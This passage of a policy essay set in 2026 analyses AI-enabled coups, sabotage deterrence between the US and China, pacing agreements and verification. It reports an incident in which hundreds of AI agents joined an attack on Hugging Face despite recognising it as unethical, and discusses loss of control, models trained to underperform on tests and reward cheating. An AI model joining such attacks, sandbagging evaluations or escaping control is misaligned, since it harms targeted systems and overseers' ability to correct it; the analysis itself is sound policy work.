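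The argument is theoretical, and it depends on how many people AI can replace. In late 2026 armies still consist of soldiers, who can refuse orders, but hacking and surveillance already need far fewer people. The Hugging Face incident gives little reason to expect AI agents to refuse as soldiers sometimes have. Wijk and colleagues report that 533 agents were active on the shared message board once the attack had picked up, and that more than 90 per cent of them quickly joined in, though agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task. A better-trained model might refuse, unless the people planning the coup had trained it.

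Davidson and colleagues recommend that AI projects write and enforce rules against such uses, check their systems for secret loyalties, and share their best systems with several independent groups. They want governments to set principles for their own use of advanced AI, watch frontier projects more closely, and buy AI for critical systems from more than one supplier. Most of this is harder with a single project, which leaves governments without a second supplier. Sharing the project's best hacking model with the legislature and the courts would make it harder for the executive to use the model against them in secret, but it would also give thieves two more places to steal it from.

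Rules also fail if those in power can rewrite them. A model trained to obey the law has no good way to respond when a president declares an emergency and cites a classified legal opinion. A project could make the rules harder to rewrite by letting any one of several bodies stop a model, but requiring all of them to agree before anyone changes what it refuses to do. Engineers could then halt a misbehaving model at once, but no single leader could quietly remove its refusals. Commanders would object to so many bodies being able to shut a model off, as the Pentagon did when it feared that Anthropic might disable Claude during an operation. The arrangement would also give little protection if one leader could dismiss the heads of all the bodies.

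## Deterrence by threat of sabotage and the three-part strategy

A single national project would also give a rival state one obvious target. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, expect rivals to attack any project that is about to give one state sole control of superintelligence. They want governments to use the threat of such attacks to restrain each other.

### A policy for each threat

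The strategy has three parts. Nonproliferation deals with terrorists and criminals. Governments track advanced chips, and developers guard their model weights and build in safeguards. Competitiveness is about national strength, and includes making AI chips at home so that a war over Taiwan, where most of the best chips are made, would not cut off the supply. Deterrence deals with rival states that try to use AI to dominate others.

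The strategy has no separate part for loss of control. Hendrycks and his co-authors put it under deterrence because they worry most about an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems design their own successors with almost no human involvement. A state might start one to leap ahead of its rivals and then lose control of the result. If rivals threaten to stop any recursion, the threat guards against both that state's dominance and its loss of control. But it does nothing about a misaligned model that was built for some other purpose. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face would not have provoked a threat from Beijing, and OpenAI would still have had to find and fix the fault.

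Some Americans favour an AI "Manhattan Project", a government crash programme to build superintelligence first. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang object that this plan depends on China waiting for the outcome without interfering. China would have a reason to strike if it expected the project to succeed, because success would leave it at America's mercy. It would also have a reason if it expected a loss of control, because that would endanger everybody. A race among private companies could end in the same two ways, so the objection applies to any American bid for superintelligence.

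### How the threat is supposed to work

The paper's name for this form of deterrence is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. The argument has four premises:

1. A state will see a rival's superintelligence as a mortal threat.
2. It can detect the project in time.
3. It can disable the project at a tolerable cost.
4. Both sides know this.

If all four are true, neither side should make the bid, because it would expect to lose the project. A state that discovered a threatening project would start with mild measures and go further only if the rival carried on:

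1. Spies find out what the rival is building and where.
2. Insiders or hackers secretly spoil the training, so that the finished model performs badly.
3. Hackers openly attack the data centre's cooling system or a nearby power station.
4. Armed forces bomb the data centre, which the paper considers probably unnecessary.
5. The state threatens targets that have nothing to do with AI, or goes to war.

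The gradual approach gives the rival several chances to stop. If the two governments have never agreed on a limit, it also shows the rival what the attacker will not tolerate.

The resemblance to nuclear deterrence is loose, as the table shows.

| | Nuclear deterrence | MAIM |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What a state fears | Destruction within hours | Domination or loss of control, perhaps after months of rapid progress |
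| How it would know | Satellites and radar detect the missiles | Spies work out what a rival's AI agents are doing |
| What it threatens | Retaliation with weapons that survive the first attack | Sabotage before the rival has attacked anyone |
| How certain the damage is | Almost certain, and nobody can replace a city | Uncertain, and engineers can rebuild a data centre |
| What the rival has to give up | Using weapons it already has | Building something it wants |

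Michael Mazarr of RAND argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that MAIM reverses the logic of the Cold War. Peace lasted then, he says, because neither superpower could strike first without suffering retaliation, whereas MAIM depends on both sides being ready to strike first. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, accept that MAIM means acting first, and compare it to American efforts to stop Iran from developing nuclear weapons. They add that nuclear deterrence has worked even though it never quite matched the theory in practice.

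The comparison with Iran answers some objections to MAIM. For example, a saboteur does not need weapons that can survive an attack. But the comparison also makes the long nuclear peace poor evidence for MAIM, and the record of stopping weapons programmes is less encouraging. North Korea built its bomb despite America's enormous military superiority. Iran also had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, while the United States and China both do.

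### Is a rival's superintelligence a mortal threat?

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a state with sole access to superhuman AI scientists could invent weapons faster than anyone could respond, and might even escape nuclear retaliation. They doubt that an American promise to use such power only for peaceful purposes would reassure Russia, for instance.

The political scientist James Fearon disputes this in his chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues. To disarm a nuclear state, an attacker would have to destroy its submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden warheads almost simultaneously. Thousands of steps would have to go right without a rehearsal, against an enemy using decoys and making some of its movements at random. If AI made submarines easy to find in the oceans, the nuclear powers could move their missile submarines to Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai. If AI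 made missile defence perfect, they could smuggle small bombs into enemy cities as criminals smuggle drugs.

Fearon thinks economic growth would do little to change this. North Korea has 7 per cent of America's population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade. China, even without superintelligence, would be far harder to conquer than North Korea. Fearon concludes that fear of a rival building superintelligence first cannot justify attacks on its laboratories, and that governments should worry more about AI helping small groups to make weapons of mass destruction.

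His case is persuasive about conquest, but the first premise could still hold for two reasons. First, humans could lose control of AI, a risk on which he says he has no considered view. Submarines would not deter a misaligned superintelligence that had no cities to lose. Second, leaders may not share his confidence. Like Brundage, Karl Mueller of RAND warns in the same volume that a mistaken belief could be enough to provoke an attack.

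The first premise also requires a large gap between the two sides. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney mainly doubt that one would open up, since China was only about six months behind in 2025 and could probably steal what it could not build. A defender of MAIM replied in the comments that once AI does the research, a few months could bring as much progress as years did before. Mazarr expects the change to be slower and more uneven. New drugs will still need trials and new weapons will still need factories, so he thinks no single moment will offer anyone complete dominance. He also reports that most accounts of official Chinese thinking describe a gradual contest, in which using AI widely matters as much as having the best model. If so, Beijing does not currently hold the belief that MAIM depends on, although a sudden American advance could change that.

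### Could a state detect the project in time?

The clearest line Hendrycks has proposed is an intelligence recursion run by thousands of AI agents. He expects a recursion to take months and to be visible enough for a rival to disrupt it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which favours stopping the development of advanced AI altogether, doubts this in *Refining MAIM* (2025), pointing out that AI takes over research gradually. A state could keep advancing in steps too small to justify an attack, a tactic known as salami slicing. Agents that write ordinary software could also switch to designing their successors without new buildings or equipment.

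Events in 2026 show how hard it is to decide when to sabotage a rival's AI research. METR estimated that AI had helped to double the pace of progress at Anthropic, but people still took part in the research. A country that waited for full automation before attacking would not have acted, while one that attacked over this speedup would have been punishing a practice that its own companies probably shared.

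Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a threat can work without a precise line. American generals have suggested that they might answer a devastating cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and no country seems willing to test how devastating it would have to be. This is a fair point about vagueness, but it helps less with detection. A cyberattack that cuts off a country's electricity is obvious, whereas a recursion might look from outside like a company running many coding agents for its customers.

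MIRI also considers the argument circular. MAIM's supporters hope the threat of sabotage will persuade rivals to accept inspections, but a state needs something like inspections to know when to carry out the threat. It could avoid this problem by threatening unrelated targets until the rival let inspectors in, but MIRI considers that close to blackmail. Hendrycks and Khoja expect states to begin with espionage and build up formal checks later. This could work, but the risk would be greatest at the start, when each side knew least about the other.

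In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold writes that American spies might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and mistake it for a bid for dominance, or might miss a breakthrough entirely. Even good spies would often raise false alarms about a rare event. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rival has a 2 per cent chance of starting a forbidden project in a given year, and that the spies would raise the alarm 80 per cent of the time if it did and 5 per cent of the time if it did not. About three in four alarms would then be false. A government could wait for more evidence after each alarm, but it might not dare to if it feared a breakthrough within weeks.

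### Progress that satellites cannot see

Chips and data centres are the easiest to watch, but Arnold warns that better algorithms, model designs and uses of data may matter just as much. DeepSeek's cheap and capable model of January 2025 surprised senior officials in both the Biden and Trump administrations. In December 2026, Anthropic stated that algorithmic gains had dominated recent progress, which strengthens Arnold's warning.

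If that is right, a foreign intelligence service that relied on counting chips could make both of Arnold's mistakes, by overestimating a laboratory with a large training budget and overlooking one with a better method. Suppose training a dangerous model takes 90,000 chips today and better algorithms cut that number by two-thirds each year. In two years it would take 10,000 chips, 0.2 per cent of the more than five million in the United States.

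Even with better algorithms, a recursion would need a lot of compute, because thousands of agents would be running experiments at once. Satellites could therefore still find the data centre, but a state would need someone inside the company, or access to its records, to learn what the agents were doing. The second premise is therefore much weaker than it would seem from counting chips, and it depends mainly on espionage or on inspections that the rival accepts.

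Arnold observes that a spy with enough access to recognise a breakthrough could also steal it. The victim therefore cannot know whether the spy is there to give early warning of a breakthrough or to copy it. Each side also has an incentive to make its progress look slower than it is.

### Could sabotage stop the project at a tolerable cost?

Hendrycks and Khoja think current AI development is easy to disrupt. It depends on huge, hot data centres that are hard to put underground, laboratories with lax security, and supply chains that a powerful state could block for months or years. Protecting all this would take time and money that a developer would rather spend on competing.

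Disrupting a project is much easier than ending it, however. Developers watch a model's performance closely as they train it, so MIRI expects them to notice tampering and go back to an earlier saved copy. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 per cent of those it could have reached. In two role-playing exercises cited in the MIRI analysis, players acting for the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed both sides but did not stop them. Algorithms are even harder to destroy, because the researchers who invented them can start again elsewhere.

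The threat of delay may be too weak to deter a state. Mazarr, Mueller and their RAND colleague Iskander Rehman argue that a state that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project a rival destroys, so it might as well try. Suppose a project costs 10 and success is worth 1,000. If the worst that can happen is failure, the threat deters a state only when sabotage is more than 99 per cent likely to succeed. If the attack would also do 1,000 worth of damage to the rest of the country, a success rate of just under 50 per cent is enough. Strategists call the first threat denial and the second punishment. MIRI concludes that MAIM would probably have to rely on punishment, which is much more likely to start a war. A state that took the risk of losing control of its AI seriously would value success less, so a weaker threat might deter it.

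Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful even if the rival carries on. The rival would have to divert money from research to protection, and might choose less risky methods if those drew fewer attacks. Refusing to talk and fortifying its data centres would also reveal its intentions. This is a reasonable defence of a more modest policy that slows a race and makes it less reckless, but it does not support the conclusion that neither side will make the bid.

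The attacker has to consider retaliation too. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a severe cyberattack. Missiles would be more dangerous, because Americans who saw a long-range Chinese missile coming could not tell whether it carried a nuclear warhead. Hendrycks and Khoja say that deterrence works even if the victim never learns who was responsible. But a secret attack does not serve as a warning if engineers mistake it for a technical fault, and a government that suspects sabotage without proof may blame the wrong country. After an accident like the one at Hugging Face, a government might infer a deliberate attack when nobody had ordered one.

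### Would the other side back down?

In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, first published on a personal Substack, Delaney restates the argument as three claims and assigns each a probability. Delaney's example assumes that the United States leads and China threatens sabotage.

| Claim | Probability if the earlier claims hold |
| --- | --- |
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if America alone gets superintelligence | About 70% |
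| China attacks, and delays American AI by at least six months | About 60% |
| The United States backs down rather than risk a world war | About 60% |

Multiplying the three gives about 25 per cent. The estimates are personal judgements, but small errors in them would not change the result much. If each figure were ten points higher, the product would be 39 per cent.

The same figures give a 42 per cent chance that the first two claims hold. They therefore also imply, though Delaney does not spell this out, a chance of about 17 per cent that China attacks effectively and the United States refuses to back down. It would be hard to call a policy with those odds stable. An American government that shared these estimates might decide not to race, or might race in secret, which would make detection harder.

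American leaders could refuse because they think China is bluffing, since it has issued many "final warnings" that came to nothing, or because they fear looking weak at home. China could make it easier for them to agree by offering to slow its own development too. Delaney thinks China would probably agree to that if it were frightened enough to attack. Such a deal might not satisfy Russia, which has little chance of catching up and so has more reason to use force.

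Governments now treat training a model as normal and bombing a data centre as an outrage. Hendrycks and Khoja expect this to change as officials recognise the stakes, and note that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. They regard a bid for total dominance as aggression and sabotage as self-defence. The RAND scholars call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". In a crisis, each side would probably adopt the view that favoured its own position. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr fear "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror" in which both sides nervously watch each other.

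Critics have also complained that the paper mixes prediction with advice. In the discussion of *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, Hendrycks's own post about it, one reader objected that it presented a desired outcome as inevitable. The prediction and the advice need different evidence. States may well sabotage each other's laboratories whether or not anyone recommends it, and agreed rules might then make the attacks less dangerous. But a government that announces a doctrine of sabotage could also start a conflict that would otherwise not have happened. Delaney thinks the choice depends on how bad a nuclear war would be, how likely engineers are to solve misalignment without a long delay, and how much worse a future dominated by one country would be than a shared one.

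### Do the three parts fit together?

The parts of the strategy conflict most over chip controls. China can tolerate an American lead as long as it expects to catch up, by its own efforts or by theft. If the controls leave it without the chips to run even a stolen model, sabotage becomes one of its few remaining options. Controls meant to strengthen the United States would then make the first premise of MAIM more likely to be true. In his post, Hendrycks distinguishes between other compute controls and those that keep compute from terrorists, which need not threaten China. But the export controls in force since 2022 are aimed at China, and Chinese planners are unlikely to see them as a measure against terrorism.

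Making chips at home causes a similar problem. Factories in Arizona would protect the American supply if China blockaded Taiwan, but they would also remove one of the weak points that make an American AI project easy to disrupt. China would see the United States gaining compute and becoming harder to stop, which is also what it would see if the United States were preparing the kind of bid for dominance that MAIM is meant to deter.

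Security against theft can conflict with deterrence. A laboratory needs strong defences to keep its weights from criminals, but if those defences also keep out foreign intelligence services, a rival has to guess what is inside. Hendrycks and Khoja advise states not to fortify their projects in ways that look like a drastic escalation. Delaney concludes more bluntly that anyone who wants MAIM to work should not pursue the highest level of cybersecurity. A laboratory could in principle aim for defences that stop criminals but not states, but this is becoming harder as AI improves criminals' hacking. Leaving weights within reach of Chinese spies would also give up much of the American lead.

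Two proposals from RAND scholars would instead protect AI projects from attack. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, recommend making the AI industry more resilient, so that an attack on it would achieve little. Mazarr would also disperse and defend data centres, and have the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects. If capabilities grow gradually, this is safer than leaving data centres exposed, because neither side needs a way to stop the other quickly. If one side could pull far ahead within months, strong defences would protect the project its rival most feared, and a promise not to attack would be hard to keep.

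Some measures serve several parts of the strategy. Checks on the location of chips would make it harder for smugglers to supply terrorists, and could help rivals confirm where large projects are. Using AI widely in hospitals and factories makes a country stronger without starting a recursion. The strategy fits together best if a state competes in these ways and limits automated AI research, but its rival would need a way to verify that limit. If China had no way to do so, it would have to trust that the United States was not making a bid for dominance, even while chip controls aimed at China and new factories at home gave the United States most of what it would need for one.

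## Agreeing to limit the pace of development

A state that fears its rival's AI research can threaten to sabotage it, or the two can agree on limits that apply to both. An agreement is less likely than a threat to start a war, but it works only if each side believes the other will keep it. The two states can agree to pace research rather than halt it. Pacing means limiting how fast frontier models gain capability, so that engineers have time to find out how each model misbehaves before they build a stronger one.

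Suppose the United States is eight months ahead of China and runs its research at half speed. If China continues at full speed, the American lead shrinks by half a month every month and disappears after 16 months. If China also halves its speed, the lead stays the same and engineers in both countries get twice as long to study each step. The leader therefore gives up little in a joint slowdown. The follower gets the same extra safety but agrees to stay second, so it needs a further reason to join, such as a strong fear of misaligned AI, something valuable in return, or the prospect of worse treatment if it refuses.

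### Amodei's three steps

Amodei (2026) set out the best-known plan on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He had seen little point in slowing down in 2023, when models were too weak to act as agents or to deceive anyone in a significant way. Studying them to learn about alignment, he writes, would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He changed his mind because AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer of 2026, as it helped to build its own successors, and because the attack on Hugging Face worried him. He thought that within six to 12 months an equally misaligned but more capable swarm of agents might take over the entire internet through a network of hijacked computers.

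His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators, such as METR, lasting access like an employee's. They check whether the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents, and help to assess how it trains its models as well as the models themselves. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes station inside banks.
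2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Governments would have to help, because some of this coordination is legally difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as that is possible and they can verify compliance.

Only Anthropic made a commitment, and only to the first step. It has since begun working with embedded evaluators, but no law requires it to keep them. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) outlines a law that would bind every frontier company. It would require risk assessments, testing, audits and embedded evaluators. It would also set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement (also called an intelligence recursion) and provide for pacing the frontier as a whole.

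According to Bauschard's *The Race to What?* (2026), Amodei thinks that if China does not slow down, democracies should slow down only by the length of their lead. He believes Chinese projects would otherwise pull ahead, take the alignment risks that American companies were avoiding, and perhaps give China the means to dominate democracies militarily. He also wants to keep that lead long. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he urged Washington to keep advanced chips and chipmaking machines out of China, and to act against smuggling and the remote use of chips held abroad.

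Amodei thinks an extra year or two of work on alignment could greatly reduce the danger, but the American lead in late 2026 is only about two to eight months. The United States would need a much longer lead or China's cooperation to gain that much time. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks even two years is too short, because making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. He wants the United States to pause research as soon as possible, show China that it is serious, and negotiate. If China were determined to race anyway, he would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without losing. Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable. They disagree mainly about how hard alignment is, which nobody can yet measure.

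### How companies and governments answered

Altman agreed within hours that the industry needed to limit the pace of frontier AI development, and said OpenAI would give outside evaluators access too. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic is a major customer for Musk's data centres. The venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya objected that Amodei was arguing for concentrating power in Anthropic.

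Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, shares Amodei's worry about a race to the bottom but doubts that the industry should police itself. He points out that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors at the time and preparing to go public. A slowdown that preserves everyone's relative position benefits the leading company, just as it benefits the leading country. This is a good reason for someone other than the leading company to set the limits, though it does not make the danger any less real.

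The American government gave little help. Leicht and Singer (2026), in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, reported that Trump had indicated he was not interested and that Congress seemed unlikely to act in time. Some people also thought the president could use antitrust law to stop the companies from coordinating, since competitors who agree to hold back their products can look like a cartel. Later in September, Trump's adviser David Sacks praised the companies for signing the White House accord, which does not limit the pace of development.

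China's foreign ministry dismissed the calls for pacing as "fearmongering". Its commerce ministry called Amodei's essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI", although Amodei does not speak for the US government. The state newspaper Global Times gathered three researchers to criticise the plan. One of them, Xiang Ligang, pointed out that Amodei accepts that pacing will eventually require China's cooperation, but in the meantime wants to restrict China's chips, compute and models and widen the American lead.

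That criticism has some force. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib and Goldstein 2026) argues that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that Washington must therefore be ready to threaten to throttle China. But a threat persuades only if the other side can avoid the harm by agreeing. Amodei would keep export controls in place even while the two countries coordinated, so China would be slowing down without getting any relief from them. A government that wanted a deal might have to offer some chips or other trade in return, and accept losing part of its lead.

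Leicht and Singer think China's position may change as its own companies see more evidence of catastrophic risk in their models. The two governments had begun to cooperate in a small way by the end of September, when Xi's state visit produced a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

### Perplexity as a limit on capability

Parties have to agree on what a limit applies to before they can keep to it. On 30 November Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability and revise them over time. A company could pass each limit only after showing that it had adequate safeguards. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. They disclosed that OpenAI had paused the training and evaluation of its top models in September at "a real competitive cost". The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's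 Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) notes that their essay names no outside verifier.

Their measure comes from *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist (Pachocki, 2026). Developers first train a model to predict the next fragment of a text, a stage called pretraining, and perplexity measures how well it does this. Suppose a model gives the correct fragment a probability of 1/2 the first time, 1/4 the second and 1/8 the third. The product is 1/64, and its cube root is 1/4. Perplexity is the inverse, 4, which means that the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely fragments each time. Researchers usually report the natural logarithm of perplexity, called loss, which is about 1.39 in this example. A model that predicts better has a lower loss.

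OpenAI measures loss on private code that it keeps out of training. Loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and by the time it reached about 0.76, models had begun to solve open mathematical problems. If these losses use natural logarithms, perplexity fell only from about 2.7 to 2.1. Models with very different abilities can therefore have similar losses, so a limit based on loss would require precise measurement.

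Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's own figures on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and offered to work on shared measures. He agrees that loss is useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he argues that it leaves out much of what makes a model capable, because it does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward a model for good results. GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, about 0.904, but GPT-4o scores 127 on Anthropic's index of capability and o1 scores 142.5.

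Kaplan also thinks companies could easily game the measure. For example, a company might leave some kinds of code out of pretraining and teach them to the model afterwards. Even honest companies would have a reason to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he warns "may be a more dangerous path". This is a serious objection to a measure meant to keep AI controllable, because a model trained to earn rewards may also learn to get them by cheating. Since each company uses its own code as the test, nobody can compare results between companies. A shared test would solve this only if all the companies could keep it out of their training data.

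In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimates how much progress would continue under a cap on perplexity. Among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity, capability still rose about half as fast as it did at the open-weight frontier (plausibly 35 to 75 per cent as fast). If closed models behave similarly, a cap would at most halve the speed of progress. It might slow progress less than that, because companies that could no longer improve pretraining would put more effort into other ways of improving their models. Even so, halving the pace would give safety researchers a good deal of extra time.

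### Compute, capability or deployment

An agreement could instead limit the compute developers use or the models they release. The last column of the table shows what would happen to a country that kept the agreement while its rival broke it.

| What the agreement limits | What inspectors measure | How a company could get round it | Cost of complying alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Compute for research and training | Chips and the hours they run | Find algorithms that do more with the same chips | High, because research slows down |
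| Capability | Test scores or perplexity | Hide its best model, or train it to do badly on the tests | High, because the best models have to wait |
| Deployment | Which models customers and agencies can use | Use the model inside the company | Lower, because research continues while sales wait |

Compute is the easiest of these to count, but a fixed limit on it allows more capable models as algorithms improve. Kaplan reports that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, the threshold for California's law on frontier models. A commenter in Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, prefers to measure perplexity because much of the recent acceleration in AI research comes from using compute more efficiently.

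Limits on deployment help prevent misuse by keeping dangerous models away from criminals. They do less to keep AI controllable, because models can cause harm before release, as when agents attacked Hugging Face during tests. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, suggests instead that companies cap the compute they use for research but keep selling their existing models. This protects the economic and military use of AI but does nothing about faults in models already on sale.

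A limit on capability most directly addresses the danger that worries people, but it requires inspectors to see the models. A reasonable compromise would be to use the amount of compute to decide which projects to inspect, and tests of capability and alignment to decide whether they may continue. The compute threshold would have to fall as algorithms improved.

### How the parties could check

In July 2026, nearly 1,400 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement calling for the tools to deliberately pace automated AI research. Much of what they asked for is verification, ways for one party to check that another is keeping an agreement. The table compares four approaches to verification. The entries on readiness are rough judgements, since nobody has tried any of these methods under an agreement to limit AI.

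| Method | What it could show | Readiness in late 2026 | Secrets at risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chip records | Who owns how many advanced chips | Manufacturers know their first buyers, but smuggled and resold chips disappear from view | The size and owners of computing projects, including military ones |
| Data centre inspections | Whether the declared chips are there and what they are doing | Inspectors could count chips today, but checking the work without exposing it is much harder | Customers, research methods and possibly model weights |
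| On-chip mechanisms | Where a chip is and how developers use it | Location checks are fairly simple, but tamper-proof reports on training need more development | Little if the reports are narrow, though owners may fear a hidden back door |
| Intelligence gathering | Undeclared sites and what leaders intend | Spy agencies do this now, but may miss new algorithms | Anything the spies find |

Chip records make inspections much more efficient. Suppose a company declares 100,000 chips and secretly uses 1,000 of them for forbidden training. Inspectors who check 300 chips at random have a 95 per cent chance of picking at least one of the 1,000. Random checks cannot find chips in unrecorded buildings, so inspectors would also need satellites and informants. American records would not help them check chips that Huawei makes for Chinese customers, so China would have to open its own records.

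A location check uses the speed of light to limit how far away a chip can be. If the chip responds to a trusted server within two thousandths of a second, it must be within 300 kilometres of that server. The check reveals almost nothing about what the chip is doing, but a country that buys foreign chips may worry that a mechanism for reporting their location could also switch them off. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over supposed back doors in its H20 chip.

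Checking what developers are training is harder. One method would let inspectors test a company's account of a training run without seeing the model:

1. At regular intervals, the company saves a copy of the model and gives inspectors its digital fingerprint, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the copy.
2. The inspectors later choose part of the run at random.
3. The company repeats that part on a sealed computer that both sides trust.
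4. If the result does not match the next fingerprint, the inspectors investigate.

This would work best for pretraining, in which a model trains on a fixed set of texts. In reinforcement learning, a model may run programs or search the internet, and nobody can repeat that exactly. The two governments would also have to agree on a computer that neither could tamper with. Embedded evaluators avoid these problems because they can read the records, but the United States is very unlikely to give Chinese evaluators the access that an OpenAI employee has, and China might not believe American evaluators.

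Leicht and Singer call the science of verification "nascent" and say it is not yet clear what is technically possible. IFP, a Washington think tank, recommends that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures, and that countries with national AI institutes build the technical capacity together. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* expresses more confidence that rules on AI development can be verified, and cites nuclear arms control as a precedent. Arms control shows that bitter rivals can accept inspections, but algorithmic progress is harder to inspect than uranium enrichment, because enrichment needs large plants and a single researcher can take a better algorithm home. The doubts that Arnold and MIRI raised in 2025 about monitoring a rival from outside also apply to verifying an agreement, although inspectors with a right of entry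 would see much more than spies do.

### When imperfect checks are good enough

If checks are weak, an agreement can give an advantage to a party that cheats, because only those who comply slow down. American companies may also find it harder to cheat than a secret Chinese project would, because they have embedded evaluators, are covered by a free press and employ hundreds of people who have publicly asked for limits on the pace of development. An agreement with equal terms could therefore slow the American side much more than the Chinese side.

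Supporters of an agreement can reply that a country with a large enough lead does not need to catch cheating at once. Suppose the United States and China both promise to work at half speed, and China, which is eight months behind, secretly continues at full speed. It gains half a month every month, so it needs 16 months to catch up. If inspectors have a 10 per cent chance of discovering the cheating each month, China has only a 19 per cent chance of catching up undetected. If they discover it after six months, the United States is still five months ahead and can speed up again. With a US lead of only two months, China would need four months to catch up and would have a 66 per cent chance of doing so undetected.

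The agreement is therefore much safer if the lead is at the top of the estimated range than if it is at the bottom. This reasoning also assumes that the cheating side makes steady progress. Stolen weights could close the gap overnight, and a secret project that automated its own research might close it within weeks. American officials would also have to act once they discovered the cheating, which could be difficult if the evidence was ambiguous or came from a spy they wanted to protect.

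Parrack argues that the American lead over China should be measured in compute rather than in models. He estimates that the United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China, and that a leading American company has about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart. Because research does not speed up in proportion to compute, he thinks the company's advantage might make its research about 1.9 times as fast once the two had equally good models. Even if a slowdown erased the lead in models, the American company could then pull ahead again, or match its rival's pace with less than a third of its own compute and use the rest for safety and security.

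Parrack adds that haste causes problems of its own. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have set OpenAI back by weeks or months, and the company has notified more than 100 organisations about misaligned agents. A steadier pace might therefore lose less time than it seems to. His argument is a good reply to the claim that any slowdown gives China the lead, but it depends on the United States keeping its advantage in compute. China might pool its chips in one project while American companies went on competing, or obtain many more chips if export controls failed.

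A large lead protects only the country that has it. If the United States broke the agreement, China would start eight months behind and could fall much further behind before it found proof of the violation. China would therefore need stricter verification than the United States would, or some other reason to believe that the United States would not exploit its lead.

### Reassurance without a treaty

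In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider how the United States could provide such a reason by itself. By restraint they mean a decision not to threaten other countries' survival, even if AI gave the United States the power to do so easily. They present this as serving America's own interests, because it is meant to make rivals less likely to attack before the United States acquires that power. It would not limit what American companies build. They compare it to moments in the Cold War when the United States designed its nuclear forces for stability rather than for winning a war.

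It is difficult to make a promise that rivals will believe. A president could publicly vow to use powerful AI only in ways that respect other countries' sovereignty, and breaking the vow would damage America's reputation. Political scientists call this tying hands. But a country on the verge of dominating the world might not care about its reputation, and its voters might not punish a president for deceiving an enemy. An aggressive government could therefore make the same vow and break it once it had the advantage. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem. Even a sincere promise might not last, because a later president might have different aims, or the same president might change once domination became possible. They call this the type shift problem.

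A stronger approach would make domination difficult or impossible even for a government that wanted it. Patell and Guest call such measures foreclosure guarantees, and describe the more effective mechanisms as speculative, partly because they depend on technology that does not yet exist. The United States could start sooner on measures such as writing respect for sovereignty into the documents that specify how AI models should behave. That rule would give foreigners little assurance unless they could check the versions that armed forces use, since the developer or the government could rewrite it.

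Restraint becomes more feasible if rivals are uncertain about the threat. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Chinese leaders see a 50 per cent chance that AI can give any country such dominance. If it can, they see a 40 per cent chance that the United States will get there first, and if it does, a 50 per cent chance that it would use its power to destroy their state. The combined risk is 10 per cent. If American measures reduced only the last figure, to 20 per cent, the combined risk would fall to 4 per cent. Leaders who would risk a war to avoid a 10 per cent chance of destruction might not risk one to avoid a 4 per cent chance. The promise also need not last forever if Chinese leaders expect to catch up.

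Private companies affect how rivals see the threat. Patell and Guest cite research on how Chinese military analysts reacted to AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind system that mastered the board game Go. The research found that the analysts treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power. The commerce ministry's response to Amodei's essay suggests that this view persists. A president's reassuring speech may therefore do little good if American executives are calling for an overwhelming lead at the same time.

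American promises of restraint can ease Chinese fears only about what the American government might choose to do. A Chinese leader who fully believed those promises could still fear that the United States would lose control of its AI, and only slower or safer development would reduce that fear.

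## Sharing safety knowledge and incident warnings with a rival

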